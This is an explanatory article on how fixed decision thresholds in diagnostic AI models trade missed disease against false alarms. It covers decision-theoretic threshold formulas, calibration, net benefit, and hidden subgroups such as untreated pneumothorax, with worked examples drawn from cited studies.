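# Fixed decision thresholds in diagnostic AI and the caution of clinicians when a missed disease is dangerous

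## What does a decision threshold do?

A decision threshold is the score, or the predicted probability of disease, at or above which a diagnostic system or a clinician acts. Diagnostic AI needs one because most systems turn patient data, such as an X-ray, a tissue slide or blood results, into a number rather than a diagnosis. Whoever sets the threshold decides which numbers lead to a biopsy, a referral or another scan and which lead to reassurance, and therefore which patients with the disease the system will miss. Studies of screening, the testing of people without symptoms, usually call the threshold the operating point.

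### From image to action

At a breast screening visit, a radiographer typically takes four X-ray images, two of each breast. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes how a commercial program, Insight MMG, marks suspicious spots in these images and gives each spot a score between 0 and 100. The highest score becomes the score of the whole examination. The study used a threshold of 40. If a woman's images score 12, 8, 37 and 31, her examination scores 37 and the system does not flag her. It would have flagged her if one image had scored 41. The study's sample images include a cancer and a healthy woman that both scored 40, so no threshold could have classified both correctly.

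Setting a threshold and deciding what happens to the patients it flags are separate choices. At a US hospital that serves many patients with public insurance or none, Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, used a model called Mirai, which estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer within a year from her mammogram. They set the threshold to flag roughly the top tenth of scores. On study days, flagged women could have a radiologist read their images at once and have any further imaging the same day. Everyone else's images waited for the ordinary reading. The threshold flagged 525 of 4,145 women, including 17 of the 25 whose cancers were found by screening. Radiologists still found the other eight women's cancers because they read every mammogram, but those women were not eligible for the faster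 service. If the same threshold had determined whether a radiologist read a mammogram at all, those eight cancers would have been missed.

The model turns data into a score, and a separate decision rule turns the score into an action. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) represents the model as a function *s* that gives patient *x* the score *s(x)*. The rule outputs 1 (act) when *s(x)* passes a threshold *τ* and 0 (do not act) otherwise, so one can change *τ* without changing *s*.

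Scores also differ in what they mean. Some only rank patients. Transpara, the mammography program used in *Personalized breast cancer screening with selective addition of digital breast tomosynthesis*, rounds its scores to whole numbers from 1 to 10, adjusted so that about a tenth of all examinations receive each score. A score of 10 means that a woman's examination is in the most suspicious tenth, but it does not give her probability of cancer. Other models estimate a probability. ADNEX, for instance, uses a woman's age, a blood marker and several ultrasound findings to estimate the chance that her ovarian tumour is malignant. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) use ADNEX to argue against the idea that a threshold is part of a model. The same model can be used in different clinics and for different decisions, with a different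 threshold in each.

### One model, two thresholds

In an invented example, a clinic tests 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have cancer, and a model estimates each patient's probability of having it. With a threshold of 20%, the system flags 40 of the patients with cancer and 95 of the 950 without it. When the clinic lowers the threshold to 5%, the system flags 48 patients with cancer and 285 without it.

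| | 20% threshold | 5% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers flagged (true positives) | 40 | 48 |
| Cancers missed (false negatives) | 10 | 2 |
| Healthy people flagged (false positives) | 95 | 285 |
| Healthy people left alone (true negatives) | 855 | 665 |
| Sensitivity | 40/50 = 80% | 48/50 = 96% |
| Specificity | 855/950 = 90% | 665/950 = 70% |
| Positive predictive value | 40/135 = 29.6% | 48/333 = 14.4% |
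| Negative predictive value | 855/865 = 98.8% | 665/667 = 99.7% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the threshold flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the threshold does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the true diagnosis, which nobody knows at the time of the test. The predictive values are conditional on whether the patient was flagged, which is all the doctor and patient have to go on. At the 20% threshold, a flagged patient has about a 30% chance of cancer, although the threshold's sensitivity is 80%.

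The model and the patients' scores are the same in both columns. Lowering the threshold from 20% to 5% flagged 198 more patients. This caught 8 cancers that would have been missed and added 190 false alarms, about 24 for each extra cancer. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the table doesn't measure. A formula can turn a judgement about those harms into a threshold.

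Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the rule classifies correctly, is a bad guide here. It is 89.5% at the 20% threshold and 71.3% at the 5% threshold, but a rule that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate and miss every cancer. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) show the same problem in real data with a rare outcome and conclude that default thresholds are unsuitable for safety-critical medical uses.

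Real models behave like the invented one. Wynants and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as 'the' sensitivity of a risk model". In the data they present, ADNEX had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 70% at a 10% threshold, compared with 76% and 90% at a 50% threshold. Raising the threshold therefore increased the number missed out of every 100 cancers from 3 to 24.

Lowering a threshold does not add a fixed number of false alarms for each miss it prevents, though. *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* reports the effect of lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.20 on a model that reads prostate biopsies. In one group of 234 cases, misses fell from 9 to 5 and false alarms rose from 9 to 14. In another group of 164, misses fell from 10 to 7 and false alarms stayed at 11. The trade-off depends on how many cases with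 cancer, and how many without, score between the old threshold and the new one.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a model's sensitivity on the vertical axis and its false alarm rate (1 minus specificity) on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. The invented model contributes two points, one at a 10% false alarm rate and 80% sensitivity, and the other at 30% and 96%. A very high threshold flags nobody and sits at the bottom left corner, while a very low one flags everybody and sits at the top right. The area under the straight lines joining these four points is about 0.90.

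That area is called the AUC (area under the curve), and it is the figure that studies of diagnostic AI most often report first. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 means that every patient with the disease scores higher than every patient without it.

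The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the deployed threshold. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with the ADNEX model. In 894 women with ovarian tumours, 434 of them malignant, the model had an AUC of 0.91 and missed 20 cancers at a 10% threshold. If every predicted probability were divided by 100, the order of the women and the AUC would stay the same, but no predicted risk could exceed 1%. Nobody would reach the 10% threshold, and the rule would miss all 434 cancers. The whole ROC curve does not help much either, because ROC plots usually omit the thresholds. Van Calster, Wynants and colleagues (2020) criticise this omission in *ROC curves for clinical prediction models part 3. The ROC plot*.

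A high AUC means that some thresholds offer a reasonably good trade-off between missed disease and false alarms, but it doesn't show which threshold a hospital is using. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of AI reading mammograms alone and found an average AUC of 0.890. Nine studies gave enough detail to calculate sensitivity and specificity at the thresholds they had used. The summary sensitivity was 73.3% and the specificity 92.4%, so the AI missed roughly one cancer in four. The system in *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader* had an AUC of 0.896, and at its chosen threshold it missed 29 of 105 cancers and raised 349 false alarms among 4,893 mammograms without cancer.

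### Calibration and prevalence

A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match what happens: of the patients it gives a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 have the disease. A probability threshold corresponds to the stated risk only if the model is well calibrated near that threshold. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham. Their AUCs in a study of two million patients were almost identical, 0.771 and 0.776. But at a 20% threshold, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 and NICE Framingham would select 206, because NICE Framingham overestimated risk. The invented model also overestimates risk slightly for the 198 patients with scores from 5% up to 20%: 8 of them had cancer, which is 4%, lower than any score in the group. Flores and colleagues note that even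 a perfectly calibrated model is useless if it gives everyone the average risk. In the invented clinic, such a model would give every patient 5%, so any threshold would flag all of them or none.

Prevalence is the share of tested patients who have the disease, 5% in the invented clinic. It strongly affects how likely a flagged patient is to have the disease. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues built their set of mammograms so that half came from women with cancer, and 261 of the 276 examinations that the AI flagged were from women with cancer, a positive predictive value of 95%. Cancer is much rarer in ordinary screening, and Chung and colleagues' hospital found about 6 cancers per 1,000 women. If the AI kept the same sensitivity (69%) and specificity (96%) in such a population, only about one in ten flagged women would have cancer. Prevalence also affects calibration. A model developed where a disease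 is common may overstate risk where it is rare, and one developed where it is rare may understate risk where it is common, so that more sick patients fall below the same threshold.

### What "fixed" means

A fixed threshold is a single number that is set before the system goes into use, applies to every patient, and does not change afterwards. The threshold of 40 in the Swedish mammography study is an example. It was chosen in an earlier study so that the AI's specificity would match that of the average radiologist in ordinary screening. Of the nine mammography studies from which Ciurescu and colleagues took sensitivity and specificity, three used a threshold that matched a human reader's specificity, two used the one that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, and four used one that the vendor recommended or that came with the model.

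A model and its threshold can be fixed separately. The trade outlet MedTech Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the US market were "locked", meaning that the algorithm could not adapt or change over time. In principle, a hospital can move the threshold on a locked model, as the invented clinic did, and a manufacturer can retrain a model and keep the old threshold. Studies often lock both because adjusting either after seeing the results would make the system look better than it is. In *MRI-based preoperative WHO grade prediction in meningioma*, Huryol, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026) locked both for a model that predicts from brain scans whether a meningioma, a common brain tumour, is of a more aggressive grade. They set the threshold at 0.51 using patients from four hospitals and applied it unchanged at a fifth, where the model caught 41% of the higher-grade tumours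 with a specificity of 91%.

Human readers' thresholds are less fixed. In the Swedish study, radiologists read the set in which half the cases were cancer without AI and without knowing how much cancer it held. Their sensitivity was 81% and their specificity was 67%, compared with 61% and 98% for the radiologists who had originally read the same images in routine screening. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and unintentionally began to flag cases on weaker signs. This is an interpretation, because the two groups were different people working under different conditions. It also concerns how common the disease was, not how much harm a miss would do.

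A fixed threshold applies the same cutoff score to every patient, however dangerous a missed disease would be for that patient. Challen and colleagues have criticised medical AI as insensitive to the impact of its errors. On the usual account, clinicians act on weaker suspicion when more is at stake. If they do, and if their caution finds disease that would otherwise go undetected, a threshold that does not vary with the stakes removes a protection that patients already have.

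## What threshold is right when missing the disease is worse than a false alarm?

The more harmful a missed disease is compared with a false alarm, the lower the threshold should be. The exact relationship comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer applied decision theory to medical treatment in 1975. In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) believe that Pauker and Kassirer were the first to derive the threshold.

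### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a patient has a disease with probability *p*, and a doctor must either act, for example by operating, or wait. The patient will turn out to be a true positive, a false positive, a false negative or a true negative. Each outcome involves some harm, which one can measure in deaths, complications or lost years of healthy life. Over many patients with the same *p*, the average harms are:

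- acting: *p* × (harm of a true positive) + (1 − *p*) × (harm of a false positive)
- waiting: *p* × (harm of a false negative) + (1 − *p*) × (harm of a true negative)

The doctor should act when the first is smaller. Let *H* be the extra harm that acting does to a patient without the disease, which is the harm of a false positive minus the harm of a true negative. Let *B* be the harm that acting spares a patient with the disease, which is the harm of a false negative minus the harm of a true positive. Rearranging the two lines shows that acting is better when

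*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

The left side is the expected gain from acting and the right side is the expected loss. They are equal when *p* is

*t* = *H* / (*H* + *B*)

and this is the decision threshold. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the same formula as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), which makes it plain that only the ratio of *B* to *H* matters. That ratio is the cost ratio: how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, with each error compared to the correct decision for the same patient. A cost ratio of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, 4 gives 20%, 9 gives 10%, 19 gives 5% and 99 gives 1%.

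Among patients whose risk is exactly 10%, a 10% threshold produces nine false alarms for each case of disease found. People often apply this ratio to everyone the system flags, but most of those patients are well above the threshold, so the overall ratio is lower. When Wynants and colleagues applied a 10% threshold to ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, there was less than one false alarm for every two cancers caught.

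The formula also works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose that in the invented clinic with 1,000 patients, a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so the formula gives a threshold of 5%. Lowering the threshold from 20% to 5% prevented 8 misses, which are as bad as 152 false alarms, but it added 190 false alarms. The clinic would have done better to stay at 20%, because the model overestimated the risk of the extra patients it flagged.

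Djulbegovic and colleagues point out another limit. The formula treats the chance of disease and the harm of disease as separate quantities, but sometimes the "disease" is the event that treatment is meant to prevent. For example, a patient who has had a blood clot may take a blood thinner to avoid another one, and the formula would count the second clot twice, as both the disease and its harm. For such cases they derive a threshold for the risk of the event, equal to the harm of the treatment divided by the proportion of events it prevents. If a drug prevented 80% of clots and caused an equally serious bleed in 2% of patients, it would be worth taking when the risk of a clot was above 2.5%. For a patient who considered a bleed twice as bad as a clot, the threshold would be 5%.

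### Testing before treating

Doctors can often order another test before deciding. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) therefore replaces the single threshold with two. Below the lower one, the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

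The reasoning is that a test is only useful if its result could change the decision. At the testing threshold, a positive result raises the probability of disease exactly to *t*. At the test-treatment threshold, a negative result lowers it exactly to *t*. The formulas, as given by de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, are:

- testing threshold = (1 − specificity) × *H* / [(1 − specificity) × *H* + sensitivity × *B*]
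- test-treatment threshold = specificity × *H* / [specificity × *H* + (1 − sensitivity) × *B*]

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat tuberculosis before a laboratory can grow the bacteria, and the older microscope test misses many cases. In the calculations that de Rooij and colleagues review, the threshold for treating tuberculosis of the lungs is about 2% to 3% when no further test is available. If the threshold is 3% and a rapid genetic test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, both within the ranges they report, the testing threshold is about 0.1% and the test-treatment threshold is about 13%. A patient with a 20% chance of tuberculosis before the test would still have a chance of about 5% after a negative result. That is above 3%, so the doctor should treat the patient regardless of the test result.

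These formulas leave out the harm and cost of the test itself. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* adds them, which narrows the range of disease probabilities in which testing is worthwhile. If the tuberculosis test did a tenth as much harm as an unnecessary course of treatment, the lower threshold would rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and the upper one would fall from 13% to 12%. An invasive test such as a biopsy could narrow the range much more.

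The same reasoning applies to a diagnostic model, because a flag often leads to another test rather than straight to treatment. The harm of a false positive is then mostly the harm of that test. Wynants and colleagues note that sending a woman for an MRI scan would normally require a lower threshold than operating on her. They add that where waiting lists are long, a false positive also harms other patients by delaying treatment they need.

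### Counting the harm with ADNEX

Wynants and colleagues apply the formula to surgery for ovarian tumours, measuring harm as the percentage of women who die or suffer severe complications. They put this at 95% for a false negative, because of late diagnosis and treatment outside a specialist cancer unit, and at 15% for a true positive, because some women do badly even when doctors find the cancer early. They put it at 5% for a false positive, because of complications from unnecessary surgery, and at 0% for a true negative, because the ultrasound scan is very safe.

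The benefit of a true positive is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. A woman with a 10% chance of cancer has an expected harm of 6 if surgeons operate (0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5) and 9.5 if they don't (0.1 × 95). For a woman with a 3% chance, the figures are 5.3 and 2.85, so she is better off without the operation. The ratio of the benefit of a true positive to the harm of a false positive is 80 / 5 = 16. Using 95 instead of 80 would give 19 and leave out the harm that women with cancer suffer even when doctors make the right decision.

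The study also reports ADNEX's sensitivity and specificity at several thresholds, in a group where 41% of women had cancer. From these figures we can calculate how many missed cancers and false alarms there would be at each threshold among 1,000 such women, 410 with cancer and 590 without.

| | 6% threshold | 31% threshold | 50% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 88% | 76% |
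| Specificity | 61% | 85% | 90% |
| Cancers missed | 8 | 49 | 98 |
| False alarms | 230 | 89 | 59 |
| Errors of either kind | 238 | 138 | 157 |
| Total cost | 7,957 | 10,529 | 14,317 |

The total harm score includes 15 for each cancer caught. Dividing the score by 100 gives the expected number of women who die or suffer severe complications, which is about 80 at the 6% threshold, 105 at 31% and 143 at 50%. The 6% threshold leads to the least harm, even though it produces by far the most errors.

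With these weights, operating on all 1,000 women without using the model would give a total harm of 9,100. That is more than using ADNEX with a 6% threshold, but less than using it with a threshold of 31% or 50%. A badly chosen threshold would therefore make ADNEX harmful, even though it is a good model by the usual measures.

The estimates of harm do not have to be exact, though. A threshold of 10%, which Van Calster and colleagues say is often recommended for ADNEX, gives a total cost of 8,019, less than 1% higher than at 6%. Doubling the assumed harm of a false positive from 5 to 10 would raise the ideal threshold only to 11%. Reliable figures for these harms are rare, and doctors and patients often weigh them differently, but a rough estimate is enough to rule out thresholds of 31% or 50% here.

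### What the usual statistical choices assume

Many researchers choose a threshold without estimating the harm of a missed disease or a false alarm. The threshold still implies a ratio between those harms, usually one that few doctors would defend.

Much software uses a default threshold of 50%. For a well-calibrated model, this is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Choosing the threshold that produces the fewest errors also treats them as equally bad, because it counts every error once. For a perfectly calibrated model, that threshold would be 50% too. For ADNEX it was 31%, because the model underestimated risk in the range between the two. The published figures imply that about 60% of the women with predicted risks between 31% and 50% had cancer. A threshold of 31% looks more cautious than 50%, but anyone who chooses it because it produces the fewest errors is still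 treating a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary operation.

Researchers often choose the threshold that maximizes the Youden index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. The index gives equal weight to the two error rates rather than to individual misses and false alarms. If 100 patients have a disease and 900 don't, one extra miss lowers sensitivity by one percentage point, while it takes nine extra false alarms to lower specificity by as much. Choosing a threshold this way therefore treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. In general, the implied ratio of harm from a miss to harm from a false alarm is the number of people without the disease divided by the number with it. For a well-calibrated model, this corresponds to a threshold equal to the prevalence.

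Smits (2010) shows in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that the index's relative weighting of misses and false alarms depends oddly on prevalence. A miss counts three times as much as a false alarm when prevalence is 25%, but only a third as much when it is 75%. Lung cancer is more common in men than in women, but Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist caring more about missing it in one sex than in the other for that reason. The implied ratio of the harm of a miss to that of a false alarm is about 1.4 in the ADNEX data, far below the 16 that the estimated harms support, and about 166 in breast screening with 6 cancers per 1,000 women.

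The Youden index can therefore make a threshold too high or too low, depending on where a hospital uses it. The index depends only on sensitivity and specificity, so if these stay the same, it selects the same score in a research set where half the patients have cancer as in ordinary screening. But that score is right in the research set if a miss is as bad as a false alarm, and in screening if a miss is 166 times as bad. Smits objects to using the index by default, but he does not reject it altogether. In screening for a rare disease, where a positive result only means a visit to the doctor, a heavy weight on misses may be reasonable.

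Another common approach is to require a minimum sensitivity, such as finding at least 90% of cancers. Van Calster and colleagues argue that this has no basis in decision theory, because the threshold that achieves it depends on the model and the patients. For ADNEX, that threshold would be between 20% and 31%, which would be right if a missed cancer were between two and four times as bad as a false alarm.

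### Thresholds fitted to small samples

Another sample of the same patients might also produce a different threshold when the threshold is chosen from data. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) describes a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, in which the typical study had 194 participants, about 20 of them with depression. The best threshold differed from the standard one in 76% of the studies, and in 40% of those, the researchers recommended their own threshold for the population they studied.

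With only 20 cases, each person with depression accounts for 5 percentage points of sensitivity, so two or three unusual scores among them can move the "best" threshold a long way. An earlier study, which Levis and colleagues summarise, tested this with data from 13,255 people who had filled in a questionnaire about depression around childbirth. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples and picked the threshold with the highest Youden index in each. The chosen threshold ranged from 5 to 17 points in samples of 100 people, and still ranged from 8 to 13 in samples of 1,000.

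The small samples also made the questionnaire look better than it was. On average, estimated sensitivity was 7 percentage points too high in samples of 100 people and 1 point too high in samples of 1,000. This happens because researchers pick the threshold that did best in their sample, and it did best partly by chance. Levis and colleagues also found that estimates of sensitivity were too high for a second questionnaire, though less so in larger samples, using 100 studies with 44,503 participants.

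A threshold based on harms avoids most of this instability because it doesn't come from the sample. It still requires accurate probabilities from the model, and estimating those also takes data.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit measures how much good a model does at a given threshold. It counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, after scaling the false positives down to reflect how much less they matter:

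net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Here *n* is the number of patients, and *t* / (1 − *t*) is the odds of the threshold, which equals *H*/*B*. At a 10% threshold the odds are 1 to 9, so each false positive cancels a ninth of a true positive. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. It normally includes one line for treating everybody and another for treating nobody, which always has a net benefit of zero. A model is only useful at thresholds where its curve is above both lines.

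The figures that Wynants and colleagues published are enough to calculate five points on the curve for ADNEX.

| Threshold | Weight of one false positive | Net benefit of ADNEX | Net benefit of operating on everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | 0.06 | 0.387 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.378 | 0.344 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.352 | 0.263 |
| 31% | 0.45 | 0.321 | 0.145 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.253 | −0.180 |

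At 10%, ADNEX has an advantage of 0.034 over operating on everyone. Per 1,000 women, that is equivalent to finding 34 more cancers without any extra false alarms, or avoiding about 300 unnecessary operations without missing any more cancers. The advantage is much smaller at 6%, because operating on everyone is already a fairly good policy when a missed cancer is 16 times as bad as an unnecessary operation and 41% of the women have cancer.

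The figures can be compared within a row but not between rows, because each row assumes a different cost ratio. The fall in ADNEX's net benefit from 0.387 to 0.253 therefore does not show that 6% is a better threshold than 50%. For someone who thinks a false alarm is as bad as a miss, only the last row is relevant. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds between 5% and 40% for ADNEX, which correspond to cost ratios from 19 down to 1.5. Within that range, ADNEX is better than both alternatives at every threshold in the table, so the clinicians could agree to use it without agreeing on a threshold.

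Computer scientists developed a similar tool, the cost curve, which shows the harm from errors instead of the benefit from correct decisions. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) compared the two methods in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*. Their cost curve was the Brier curve, which weights each miss by 2(1 − *t*) and each false alarm by 2*t*. They proved that at any single threshold, the model with the highest net benefit also has the lowest loss on the Brier curve. A hospital that has settled on a threshold can therefore use either method to choose between models.

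Millard and colleagues also suggest adding a second line to the decision curve, the upper envelope, which shows the highest net benefit the model could achieve if someone corrected its probabilities without changing how it ranks patients. For ADNEX, if misses and false alarms are equally bad, cutting at a predicted risk of 31% instead of 50% raises the net benefit from 0.253 to 0.272. Recalibration would in that case be worth at least 19 extra cancers found per 1,000 women. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, none of the other published cut-offs does better than 10%, so recalibration seems to matter less where doctors are most likely to use the model.

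Net benefit and Brier curves can disagree when someone combines results from several thresholds. Net benefit gives a true positive the same value at every threshold, while Brier curves keep the combined weight of the two errors constant. Neither assumption is correct in general. In Millard and colleagues' example of prostate biopsy, a younger man may gain more years from early detection and is less likely to have complications from the biopsy, and both are reasons to lower his threshold. Combining results for younger and older men therefore requires explicit estimates of how the harms of a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy change with age.

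The same problem affects the Brier score, a popular measure of a model's overall accuracy that averages the squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. It equals the area under the Brier curve, so it includes thresholds no doctor would use. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) propose a version that counts only a chosen range of thresholds in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They also reviewed papers from three machine-learning conferences and found that most researchers evaluated their models at one fixed threshold or on a fixed number of top-scoring cases.

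### When the probability is uncertain

So far, we have assumed that the doctor knows the patient's probability of disease. In practice, a model only estimates it, and the estimate may be wrong for a particular kind of patient. Dominitz and Manski study this problem using *regret*, which is how much worse a decision is than the best decision given the true probability. They look for rules that keep the largest possible regret as small as possible.

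In the simplest case, treatment always cures the disease but has side effects. Welfare is 1 for a healthy person without treatment and 0 for a sick person without treatment. If treatment leaves everyone at 0.9, the threshold is 1 − 0.9, or 10%. Suppose the doctor knows only that the probability of disease is between 2% and 30%. If the doctor waits and the true probability is 30%, the regret is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. If the doctor treats and the true probability is 2%, the regret is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08, so treating has the smaller maximum regret. In general, treating has the smaller maximum regret when the midpoint of the range, here 16%, is above the threshold.

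If the doctor knows nothing about the probability, the range runs from 0 to 100% and the midpoint is 50%, so the rule favours treating whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm. But doctors usually know enough to narrow the range. If a disease affects 0.6% of a population, a group that makes up a tenth of that population cannot have a risk above 6%, even if it contains every case. The midpoint is then 3%, and at a 10% threshold the rule favours waiting.

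Dominitz and Manski also simulated the use of a single threshold for patients with different stakes. They used four equally large groups whose ideal thresholds were 90%, 70%, 30% and 10%. When the probabilities were correct, the largest possible regret was zero with a separate threshold for each group and 0.28 with the best single threshold. Using no data and deciding for each group based only on its stakes gave 0.20. In the worst case, a perfect model with one threshold for everyone was therefore worse than no model.

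This result depends on the set-up. In simulations where the estimates came from 40 patients, the single threshold had a worst case of 0.18, slightly better than using no data, because random errors sometimes pushed an estimate onto the right side of the threshold. The result also requires some groups to have ideal thresholds above 50% and others below. When a miss is worse than a false alarm for every patient, all the ideal thresholds are below 50%, and a well-chosen single threshold with correct probabilities cannot do worse than using no data. Clinicians' thresholds for ADNEX ranged from 5% to 40%. For two equal groups with ideal thresholds at those two ends, the worst case is 0.175 with one threshold between them and 0.225 without data. Giving each group its own threshold would still reduce the worst case to zero.

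A model's errors can change which threshold is best. When the true probabilities are available, a researcher can publish the model and let the doctor set the threshold from the harms of a miss and a false alarm. Dominitz and Manski show that this approach can fail when the model can't match the true pattern of risk. In one simulation of a logistic regression model with this flaw, a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, so the formula gave a threshold of 50%. That threshold had a worst-case regret of 0.31, while a threshold of 60% reduced it to 0.26.

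## How does a fixed threshold come to miss serious disease?

A fixed threshold misses a sick patient whenever their score falls below it. The threshold may suit a mild disease but be too high for a dangerous one. The model's probabilities may be wrong, or the disease may be more common than it was where the model was developed. The model may also give sick people lower scores when it is used with new equipment or a different group of patients. These causes often occur together but need different remedies, and lowering the threshold does not always help.

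### Mild and dangerous disease under one label

Developers often train a model to recognise a broad category, such as "cancer", and set one threshold for the whole category. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, imagine a model and a group of doctors that both find 95% of cancers. Most of these cancers are fairly harmless, but 5% are aggressive, and any delay in finding those shortens the patient's life. Out of 1,000 cancers, 50 are aggressive and the model misses 50, so it could miss every aggressive cancer and still match the doctors' sensitivity.

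Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon give two reasons to expect a fixed threshold to miss serious disease. The model was trained on few examples of the rare, serious type, so it probably recognises that type less well. The model also doesn't account for the greater harm of missing that type. This second problem would remain even if the model recognised both types equally well, as the formula for the threshold shows.

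Suppose that missing a slow cancer is 4 times as bad as a false alarm and missing an aggressive one is 99 times as bad. The right thresholds are then 20% and 1%. If 5% of cancers are aggressive, missing a cancer is on average 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 99 = 8.75 times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a single threshold of about 10%. A clinic that uses this threshold would send home a patient with an 8% chance of cancer, even if her scan suggests that any cancer would be aggressive and her risk is therefore eight times the 1% threshold for aggressive cancer.

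Some systems have no explicit threshold and name the most likely diagnosis. For example, a model might give a hypothetical patient with chest pain a 60% probability of a strained muscle, 30% of acid reflux and 10% of a heart attack. It would name the strained muscle, and would still do so if the probability of a heart attack rose to 40% and that of a strain fell to 45%, although few doctors would send home a patient with that risk of a heart attack.

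Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, looked for such failures in real models, including one that read chest X-rays for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the chest. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. It had apparently learned to recognise the treatment as well as the disease. Patients with a drain are already being treated and are usually in little danger, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

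The study does not report the sensitivity for each group at one threshold, but an average can hide a large difference. A threshold that caught 97% of the patients with drains and 62% of those without would still have an overall sensitivity of 90%. A lower threshold would find more of the untreated patients, but with an AUC of only 0.77, it would also flag many people without a pneumothorax. Much of the problem here is therefore the model rather than the threshold.

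The researchers also tested a model that finds hip fractures. It had an AUC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of "cervical" fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. At these rates, it missed about 12 of 643 fractures, and about 7 of the 12 were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total.

A model can do worst on a disease that is rarely urgent. In a third test, on X-rays of limbs, the model did worst on degenerative joint disease, with an AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.91 overall. The labels for that disease were poor, probably because radiologists often don't bother to report it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues argue that dangerous diseases are at particular risk because they tend to be rarer than mild ones. They call this a medical truism and did not test it. The pneumothorax result is good evidence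 that a good average can hide poor performance in the patients who most need help, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

Finding such groups is difficult if nobody has labelled them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried sorting cases automatically by the features the model had extracted from them. This worked fairly well for pneumothorax, where 17% of the cases in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. It did not separate the types of disease in the limb X-rays. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the failures that matter to patients do not always match the patient information that developers have.

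### Overconfident probabilities

A threshold can be right for every patient and still miss disease if the model's probabilities are too low. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (Jakaite and Schetinin, 2026) gives an osteoarthritis example in which a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is one third. The patients fall into three equal groups with true risks of 15%, 40% and 75%, and an accurate model would flag the second and third groups.

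An overconfident model gives probabilities that are too close to 0 or 100%. The model in the example cubes the odds of disease. A 40% risk means odds of 2 to 3, and cubing them gives 8 to 27, which is a probability of 8/35, or 23%. This is below the threshold of one third, so the model no longer flags the second group. With 100 patients in each group, misses rise from 15 to 55 and false alarms fall from 85 to 25. If each miss counts as two false alarms, the total harm rises from 115 to 135.

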